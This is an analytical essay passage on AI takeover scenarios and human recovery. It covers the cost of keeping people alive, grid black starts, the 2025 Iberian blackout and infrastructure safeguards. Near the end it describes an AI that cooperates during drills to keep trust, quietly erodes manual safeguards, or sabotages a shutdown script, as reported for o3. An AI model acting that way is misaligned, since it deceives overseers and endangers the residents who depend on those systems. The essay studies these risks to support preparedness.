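Greenblatt describes one way that slight concern for people could end in something close to neglect. The AI might care a little about people, know that it does, and never get around to acting on it. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take little effort. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely for an AI. It seems more likely to affect the upkeep of infrastructure than access to sunlight, since leaving a gap among the solar collectors takes one decision,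 while keeping the water safe takes thousands every week.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

Suppose everybody's food, water, heating, medicine and other necessities take 10% of today's world output, or very roughly $1,400 per person a year. If the AI's economy is 1,000 times larger than today's and the cost stays the same, the share is

$$\frac{0.10}{1{,}000} = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

An AI with the logarithmic goal from the earlier example spends a share of its budget on people equal to the weight it gives them. It would therefore need to give them a weight of only 0.01% to leave them enough to live on, compared with 10% in an economy of today's size.

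But the cost probably wouldn't stay the same, because growth doesn't create more land. Suppose land makes up a fifth of the cost of keeping people alive, so it takes 2% of today's output and everything else takes 8%. If the economy grows a thousandfold and land becomes a thousand times more expensive, land still takes 2% of output, while everything else falls to 0.008%. The total share is about 200 times higher than if the cost had stayed the same.

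An AI might bid up the price of land to generate solar power. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A typical solar farm of that size generates about 20 kilowatts on average, or 200 times the energy in one person's food. The AI could reduce this competition for land by growing food in tanks or moving most of its industry into space, but it would have to do one of these things first.

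Heat could be an even tighter limit. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If the AI's industry on Earth used 1,000 times as much, from fusion for example, it would give off 20,000 terawatts of heat, a sixth of the absorbed sunlight. A simple radiation balance gives about 10°C of warming, and feedbacks such as melting ice would probably add to that. An AI that stayed on Earth would have to give up growth to keep the planet cool enough for people, which could be a much larger sacrifice than feeding them. Christiano thinks that rapid industrialisation is more likely to ruin the climate than solar collectors are to block the Sun.

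Even Yudkowsky's gap might not be enough. Collectors orbiting closer to the Sun than the Earth does would eventually give off most of the energy they captured as heat. Between that heat and the sunlight through the gap, the Earth would receive about twice the energy it gets now and warm by something like 50°C. The AI would also have to shield the Earth or direct the heat elsewhere.

Keeping people alive would take the largest share of the AI's output at the start. If its economy begins at the size of today's and doubles every year, that share falls from 10% to just over 1% after three years. It reaches 0.01% only after ten years, and people who had lost their infrastructure couldn't survive that long.

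For an AI that reinvests everything else, the early cost would have a permanent effect. Let $K$ be the size of its economy, starting at $K_0$ and growing at rate $g$ when it reinvests all its output. If it spends a constant 10% of its initial output on people, then

$$\dot{K} = gK - 0.1\,gK_0, \qquad K(t) = 0.9\,K_0 e^{gt} + 0.1\,K_0$$

In the long run, the superintelligence's economy is 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If that economy doubles every year, this is the same as a delay of $\ln(1/0.9)/\ln 2 \approx 0.15$ years, or about eight weeks.

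An eight-week delay would hardly matter to a patient AI with no competitors, but an AI fighting an equal rival might lose because its economy was 10% smaller. This is why Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, even if no AI is hostile to them. Neglect could be very hard to prevent in a close race, because an AI that cared enough about people to support them in peacetime might not care enough to give up 10% of its output.

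### Could people pay their way?

People might not need the AI to care about them if they could offer it something in return. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In MIRI's example, the imaginary country of Freedonia takes six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania, also imaginary, takes ten hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45 for the same total output.

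The argument from comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, rather than with taking the other country's land. If the AI could get 20 kilowatts from the land that feeds one person, that person's work would have to be worth more to it than 20 kilowatts for trade to be the better choice. Two of today's eight-processor AI servers use about that much power, and a superintelligence could probably do more with the servers. Horses could still pull carts after people invented the car, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

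The usual reply is that taking things by force has serious drawbacks. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but doesn't, since it would gain little and make other countries trust it less. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to attack people who can defend themselves or whose allies can punish it. It is a much weaker reason not to expect neglect, because an AI that already runs the waterworks could stop running them without having to conquer anyone.

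Property would help people more than their labour would. In the simple calculation, they could afford the necessities if they owned just 0.01% of an economy 1,000 times larger than today's. But the AI would have to keep honouring their ownership, and an indifferent AI would do that only while it had something to lose by stopping.

### Who might be watching

A more speculative argument is that the AI might worry about how other powerful beings would respond. It might meet aliens who would offer it something in return for keeping people alive, or who would judge whether to trust it by how it had treated its creators. It also couldn't be sure that it wasn't in a simulation somebody had built to test it. Christiano suggests that people elsewhere who had succeeded in controlling AI could run such tests, letting AIs believe they had won and rewarding those that behaved kindly.

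Suppose keeping people alive costs a billionth of the AI's resources. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is testing it and would reward kindness with an extra 1% of those resources, the expected gain is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-8}$$

which is ten times the cost. So the AI could decide to keep people alive even if it was almost certain that nobody was watching.

But the AI can also imagine watchers who would reward it for expanding as fast as possible, and a reward would only sway it if it wanted what the watcher was offering. Soares finds such arguments implausible, though he doesn't rule out that an AI might sell copies of people's brains to aliens. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's estimates thought aliens would need an unusual kind of kindness, because most kind aliens might be just as happy to see a trillion contented beings somewhere else.

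These doubts seem serious enough that nobody should rely on the argument. But if keeping people alive takes as little of the AI's resources as Christiano thinks, the argument doesn't have to be very convincing to matter. It matters less during the early years, when keeping people alive could take 10% of the AI's output and a one-in-a-million chance of a reward wouldn't come close to justifying that. A watcher might also treat letting people die as a smaller offence than killing them.

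### Could people die out by accident?

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how an AI could kill everybody. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team concluded that launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that an engineered disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

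Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on after society had collapsed. The RAND team thought an attempt would fail unless the AI met all four requirements.

They studied whether a deliberate attempt could succeed, not whether neglect could cause extinction, but their reasons for doubting extinction apply to both. People are numerous, adaptable and scattered, and many of them depend little on large systems. Extinction through neglect alone therefore seems unlikely. An enormous disaster would still be possible, since about 800 million people would survive even if nine in ten died.

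The claim about accidents is less convincing for an AI that is expanding its industry. Chip factories already release some powerful greenhouse gases. Suppose they release 5,000 tonnes a year (a rough guess), and an indifferent AI builds a thousand times as many factories with no better filters. They would release 300 million tonnes in 60 years without the AI aiming at extinction. In Scientific American's version of the scenario, the AI evades international monitoring, but after a takeover there might be nobody left to monitor it. In response to the RAND study, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, argued that an AI that had permanently escaped human control would be in no hurry. However, the warming would be another side effect, and an AI that needed to keep its chips cool would have some reason to avoid it.

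### When neglect would be the outcome

Take people who can't survive without the AI's upkeep. Let $v$ be the most it would pay to keep them alive and $u$ the cost of the upkeep. Let $g$ be what it would gain by getting rid of them, and $k$ the cost of doing so. The AI will neglect them if

$$v < u \quad \text{and} \quad g < k$$

A completely indifferent AI always meets the first condition, because for it $v$ is zero. Whether it neglects people or kills them then depends on the second. If they would soon die anyway, $g$ is only the value of not having to wait, which makes neglect somewhat more likely. (The AI must also not be doing anything else that would kill them first.)

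For a mature superintelligence with a vast economy, $u$ and $k$ would both be tiny. Even slight concern for people would be enough to make it maintain the waterworks, but it would clear the residents away if it had even a slight interest in the land. Neglect would then require an AI with almost no feelings about people and almost no use for the Earth, such as one that had moved into space. Neglect might also happen if the AI didn't bother with matters this small, though a superintelligence could presumably spare the attention.

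Both conditions are much easier to meet soon after the AI becomes self-sufficient. Upkeep might still take several per cent of its output, so slight concern for people wouldn't be enough to justify it. Attacking people would still be risky, because they would have armies and perhaps other AIs on their side. The AI could then reasonably stop maintaining the waterworks and otherwise leave people alone. But that is also when people would have the best chance of restarting the pumps themselves.

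## Whether people could take the systems back

To restart the pumps, people would have to get into the waterworks and regain control of the equipment. They would also need spare parts, fuel, chemicals, workers who know the plant, and enough stored food and water to last until the taps ran again. One missing item can stop the work. A crew with every part it needs still can't restart the pumps if the control computer rejects its passwords or nobody knows which valve to open.

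The longer a blackout lasts, the harder it is to end, because the backup power that crews rely on runs out. The batteries that work the switches in a substation typically last between eight hours and a day, and many mobile phone masts stop working within a few hours. After a week, crews may have to bring their own electricity to operate a switch. In a 2018 exercise on Plum Island, New York, American engineers practised restarting a small grid that, in the scenario, had been without power for about a month.

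But people wouldn't have to restore everything to stay alive. Treating and pumping a cubic metre of water takes roughly half a kilowatt-hour. At 50 litres a day each, five million people would need 250,000 cubic metres, which takes about 5 megawatts on average. A few large diesel generators could supply that on roughly one tanker of fuel a day, whereas the whole region might normally use 4,000 megawatts. (Leaks would raise the figure, and the generators would have to be in the right places.)

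### How engineers restart a dead grid

Most large power stations can't start without electricity, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they generate anything. A black start gets round this in roughly the following way:

1. Operators open switches across the dead grid, so that the first generator doesn't have to supply everybody at once.
2. They start a station that needs no outside power. This is often a hydroelectric one, since a battery or small diesel generator is enough to open its water gates and magnetise its generator.
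3. They send its power along a line to a larger station, usually a gas-fired one, and start that. Long lines with no customers on them can push the voltage too high, so they connect the route a section at a time.
4. They connect customers in small blocks and raise the generators' output to match. If they connect too many, the frequency falls, the generators disconnect, and they have to begin again.
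5. Once this working area, or island, is stable, they join it to a neighbouring one. The two have to match in frequency, voltage and timing first.
6. They keep adding power stations and customers until every area is back.

A common rule of thumb is to reconnect customers in blocks that each need no more than about 5% of the capacity already running. With 200 megawatts running, that is 10 megawatts, or perhaps 8,000 homes. Homes that have been without power for several hours may draw twice as much as usual, because their fridges and heaters all start together.

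Spain's plans follow this pattern. According to the Spanish government's report on the 2025 blackout, they divide the mainland into seven zones and rely on hydroelectric stations and on links to France and Morocco.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's final report, published in March 2026, which concluded that many interacting factors caused the collapse.

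Spain's main problem was excessive voltage, whereas Texas in 2021 had too little power. Voltage rises when equipment on the grid absorbs too little reactive power, which moves back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. If it gets too high, generators disconnect to protect themselves. Many of the Spanish generators had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spain lost over 2,500 megawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. Automatic switches then cut off customers as designed, but they are meant to correct a power shortage and couldn't stop the voltage from rising.

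Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting devices called shunt reactors. They had connected about 58% of the reactors' capacity by 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), but they were switching the reactors by hand and couldn't connect the rest in time. The panel recommends automating the switching. So keeping people in charge of every switch would sometimes make a blackout more likely. Machines have to do the work that must be done within seconds, and manual controls are mainly useful for restarting the grid afterwards.

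The restart took most of a day. The times below come from the Spanish government, from the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) and from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:43 | Power from France reaches a first Spanish substation |
| 13:07 | The first customers, needing 31 megawatts, get power back |
| 14:34 | Power from Morocco returns after an unexpected disconnection, and operators restart the southern island |
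| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside power for their supporting systems |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 18:36 | Portugal receives power from Spain |
| 22:30 or 23:32 | About half of Spanish demand is back (the Spanish government gives both times) |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
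| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |

Help from neighbours made a large difference. Spain began restoring its grid with power from France and Morocco and later added its own black-start stations, which can start without outside power, while Portugal began with two such stations, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Several of Spain's own black-start attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restart those areas from adjoining ones. Telephone systems failed at distribution companies and power stations. Uncontrolled solar and wind plants also made some of the islands, the separately powered parts of the grid, unstable.

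Red Eléctrica calls the restoration a "success", according to apd.cat's *Red Eléctrica denies failures in the blackout* (2026). Spain's regulator, the CNMC, also considers it "swift and effective". But the CNMC found that nobody had ever tested the whole process, and that some of the stations in the plans weren't available when operators needed them, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

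Both judgements seem fair. The blackout is good evidence that trained people can restart a large grid within a day, even when parts of their plan fail. But it happened on a mild afternoon, most of the equipment was undamaged, the staff were at work, and the rest of Europe still had power. A restart after several weeks of neglect, without power from neighbouring countries, would probably take much longer.

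### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 a cyberattack left about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies without power. The companies had lost remote control of many substations, so they sent crews to close the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. At one company, crews restored some 30 substations in about three hours.

The Ukrainian companies restored power faster than they restored their control systems. More than two months later, their control centres still weren't fully working, and staff had to do some of the work on site. They could do this because remote control was fairly recent and crews knew how to work without it. American analysts warned afterwards that some utilities in the United States would find this harder because they relied more on automation.

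Newer substations make manual work harder in other ways. In older substations, separate copper wires run from the control panel to each switch, while in fully digital ones, measurements and commands travel over a shared network and computers decide whether a breaker may close. Most breakers still have a mechanical release and a spring that crews can wind by hand, but without working protection, a crew could close a breaker onto a damaged line and start a fire. To restore the protection safely, the crew may need a laptop with the right software and passwords.

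The number of crews matters too. If 15 crews each take an hour and a half per substation, including the drive, they can restore 30 substations in three hours. Three crews would need 15 hours, which is longer than many of the substations' batteries last. (These numbers are made up.)

### Feeding people without industry

If industry failed worldwide for months or years, food would become the hardest problem. In 2016 Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether farming could still feed everyone after an event such as a severe solar storm destroyed electricity supplies across the world. They concluded that it could if people took measures such as planting more land, growing crops that yield more calories, feeding less grain to animals, using wood ash as fertiliser and ploughing with animals.

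Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the loss of yield in more detail in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to data on farms around the world, which use very different amounts of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, and then predicted yields without industry. Yields of the main crops would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers ration their remaining supplies, and by 35–48% once those run out. Maize would lose the most and soybeans the least. Some areas in Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose as much as 95%, while most African countries would lose little because their farmers use few of these inputs now.

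A fall of 48% could still leave enough food for everyone. By one 2018 estimate, the world grows around 5,900 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day, and people need roughly 2,350. A 48% fall in all crops would leave about 3,100. That would be enough if people ate nearly all of it themselves, but if a third spoiled or never reached anybody, only about 2,050 would be left. Mass hunger would therefore depend heavily on whether people could store, move and share food without the lorries and refrigeration they use today.

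The estimates could easily be too optimistic. The model's picture of farming with few inputs is based on people who already farm that way, with suitable seeds, hand tools and sometimes oxen. A farmer in Iowa has none of these. Trained animals would also be scarce for years, because a mare usually has one foal at a time and the foal can't plough until it is about three. The 2016 plan also assumes that people cooperate during a disaster. Denkenberger and several of the later researchers belong to ALLFED, which promotes preparation for food catastrophes and so has an interest in showing that preparation would work.

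Some warnings are much more pessimistic, such as the common claim that 90% of Americans would die within a year if the national grid failed. The claim seems to go back to a 2008 congressional hearing, where the head of a commission on electromagnetic attacks accepted a figure that a congressman had taken from a novel. No published model seems to support it. Sri Lanka provides a better check on the estimates. It banned imports of chemical fertiliser in 2021 and ran short of fuel in 2022. Its 2022 rice harvest was roughly 40% smaller than the year before, which is within the range for farming without stocks, although the country still had some fertiliser and fuel.

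All of this research concerns disasters in which people are free to use whatever equipment still works. Neglect might leave them with more usable equipment, since nothing has destroyed it, or less, if an AI still controls it.

### Recovery from a halted, indifferent or competing AI

People would have the best chance if the AI had halted. Nothing would resist them, and they could search its warehouses for parts. Its data centres might stop using electricity, which would leave more for everyone else. The main problems would be a shortage of time and machines that no person understood. Older AI models could give some help if people had kept copies on computers that didn't depend on the failed system. Such a model could guide an inexperienced crew through chlorine dosing, though it might have no information about equipment that the later AI had designed.

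An indifferent AI that still controls the equipment may behave quite differently from one plant to another. If it has no use for the waterworks, it has no reason to stop people from cutting the lock off the gate and connecting the pumps to a generator. It may even give them the passwords if they ask, provided that answering takes almost no effort. But if it uses the regional power station for its own computers, it would lose any electricity that people took back, and it would probably disconnect them again. People would then do better to build a small separate supply than to fight for the power station. A few megawatts might be enough for drinking water.

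An AI that competes with people for the inputs could leave them with the equipment, the skills and a complete plan, but no transformers. If the AI obeys the law, governments can ration scarce parts instead of letting them go to the highest bidder. They already do something similar in emergencies. CNMC's *Resolución de 22 de julio de 2026* (2026) records that operators suspended Spain's electricity market under an EU emergency code after the Iberian blackout. If the AI doesn't obey the law, people could salvage parts from abandoned buildings and repair old transformers, but the supply of both would eventually run out.

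Recovery could also provoke the AI. Restarting power stations would give people more means to build a rival AI, and any electrical transformers they obtained would be unavailable to the existing one. An AI that had ignored people might then find it worthwhile to stop them. Restoring only water, food and medicine is therefore easier, and probably safer, than trying to restore everything.

### What the safeguards cost

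The safeguards below would all make recovery easier, but most of them help much more against a halted AI than against one that resists.

| Safeguard | Main cost | If the AI halts | If it won't give up control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls | A second way to run each plant, which somebody has to maintain | Crews can start straight away | Help only if the AI can't override or remove them |
| Trained reserves | Wages for people who seldom run the plant | More plants restart at once | The AI could hire them away |
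| Regular drills without AI | Less efficient running, and a small risk of causing an outage | Show which plants people can't run | The AI can cooperate until it no longer wants to |
| Stored parts and fuel | Money tied up in stock, some of which expires | Give people weeks or months more | The AI may control the warehouse |
| Several independent suppliers | Higher prices, and systems that are harder to connect | Another AI can take over | A rival AI might help people, or side with the first |
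| Slow handover | Years of lost savings | People still understand more of the equipment | People have longer to notice a problem |

Some of these measures are cheap compared with what they protect. PJM has paid its black-start stations roughly $70 million a year, about a dollar for each person it serves. Trained reserves needn't cost much more. Suppose a region of five million people has 100 waterworks, and a crew of five needs three days to restart one. Increasing the number of crews from five to 25 would cut the last town's wait for water from 60 days to 12, which bottled water and rationing might cover. If each worker costs $100,000 a year, the 25 crews would cost $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 per resident.

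These costs are hypothetical and leave out training, equipment and the reserves that other systems would need, but the total could be ten times higher and still be small compared with a typical electricity bill. Keeping up the funding is harder, because after 15 years without an emergency a reserve crew looks like waste, and a manager who cuts it will probably retire before anyone needs it.

Stored parts are more expensive. A large transformer costs several million dollars, and many are built for one site, so a spare may not fit elsewhere. But countries do keep large reserves when they take a threat seriously enough. Finland stores at least six months' supply of grain and several months' supply of fuel.

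Competition may make a slow handover the hardest safeguard to maintain. If AI would save a utility $20 million a year, waiting five years would cost it $100 million. But waiting gives people time to find out how the AI behaves in a drought, a flood or a hard winter, which a one-year trial could easily miss.

### What the rules require

Existing rules cover parts of this list, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The EU's emergency code of 2017 requires a test of each black-start station at least every three years, and telephone systems that work for 24 hours without outside power at companies with a role in the restart. Yet some telephones failed in April 2025. The European panel now recommends more realistic tests, joint training every three years and 24 hours of communications independent of public networks. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, according to Power Magazine. CNMC (2026)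 made further recommendations for the gas, fuel, rail and telecoms industries, which all depend on electricity.

In North America, NERC's standards also require each black-start station to be tested every three years, and the organisations that oversee regional grids must hold two restoration exercises a year.

Some newer duties came due in 2025 and 2026:

- EU governments had until July 2026 to identify the organisations that provide essential services. Those organisations then have ten months to take measures that include staff exercises and finding alternative suppliers.
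- American water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people had to review their risks and update their emergency plans, with deadlines spread across both years. The law doesn't make them rehearse running the plant by hand.

The EU's AI Act will require that people can override or stop high-risk AI, including AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity, but those duties don't apply yet. The American-led guidance that recommends a return to manual control is voluntary. Neither the Act nor the guidance seems to require a utility to practise running without its AI, or to keep enough people to do so.

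### If the AI won't hand back control

People can prepare for an AI halting much as they prepare for a storm, because a halted AI doesn't react to what they do. If a crew can run the waterworks during a drill, it can probably also run them after the AI crashes. A successful drill is much weaker evidence that the crew could take over from an AI trying to keep control, because that AI may step aside during the drill so that people keep trusting it.

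A superintelligence could also weaken the safeguards long before anyone tried to use them. It might show, correctly, that the manual controls cause more accidents than they prevent, and the utility would remove them. It could design a pump so efficient that nobody wanted to keep the old kind. These changes might all be real improvements, and they wouldn't look like resistance.

There is some weak evidence that current models resist being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut them down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were unclear about which task came first. In their tests the sabotage stopped once the prompt said that the shutdown took priority.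 So o3 was probably trying to finish its work rather than to protect itself. But an AI that kept control of a power station to finish some other task would still be a problem for the residents who depend on it.

The safeguards most likely to survive such an AI are physical ones that it never controls, such as valves that people turn by hand and fuel tanks kept on farms. A superintelligence trying to take them could presumably succeed, by force or through people it had persuaded. They help mainly by making interference more trouble than it is worth, which may be enough to deter an AI that no longer has a use for the waterworks.
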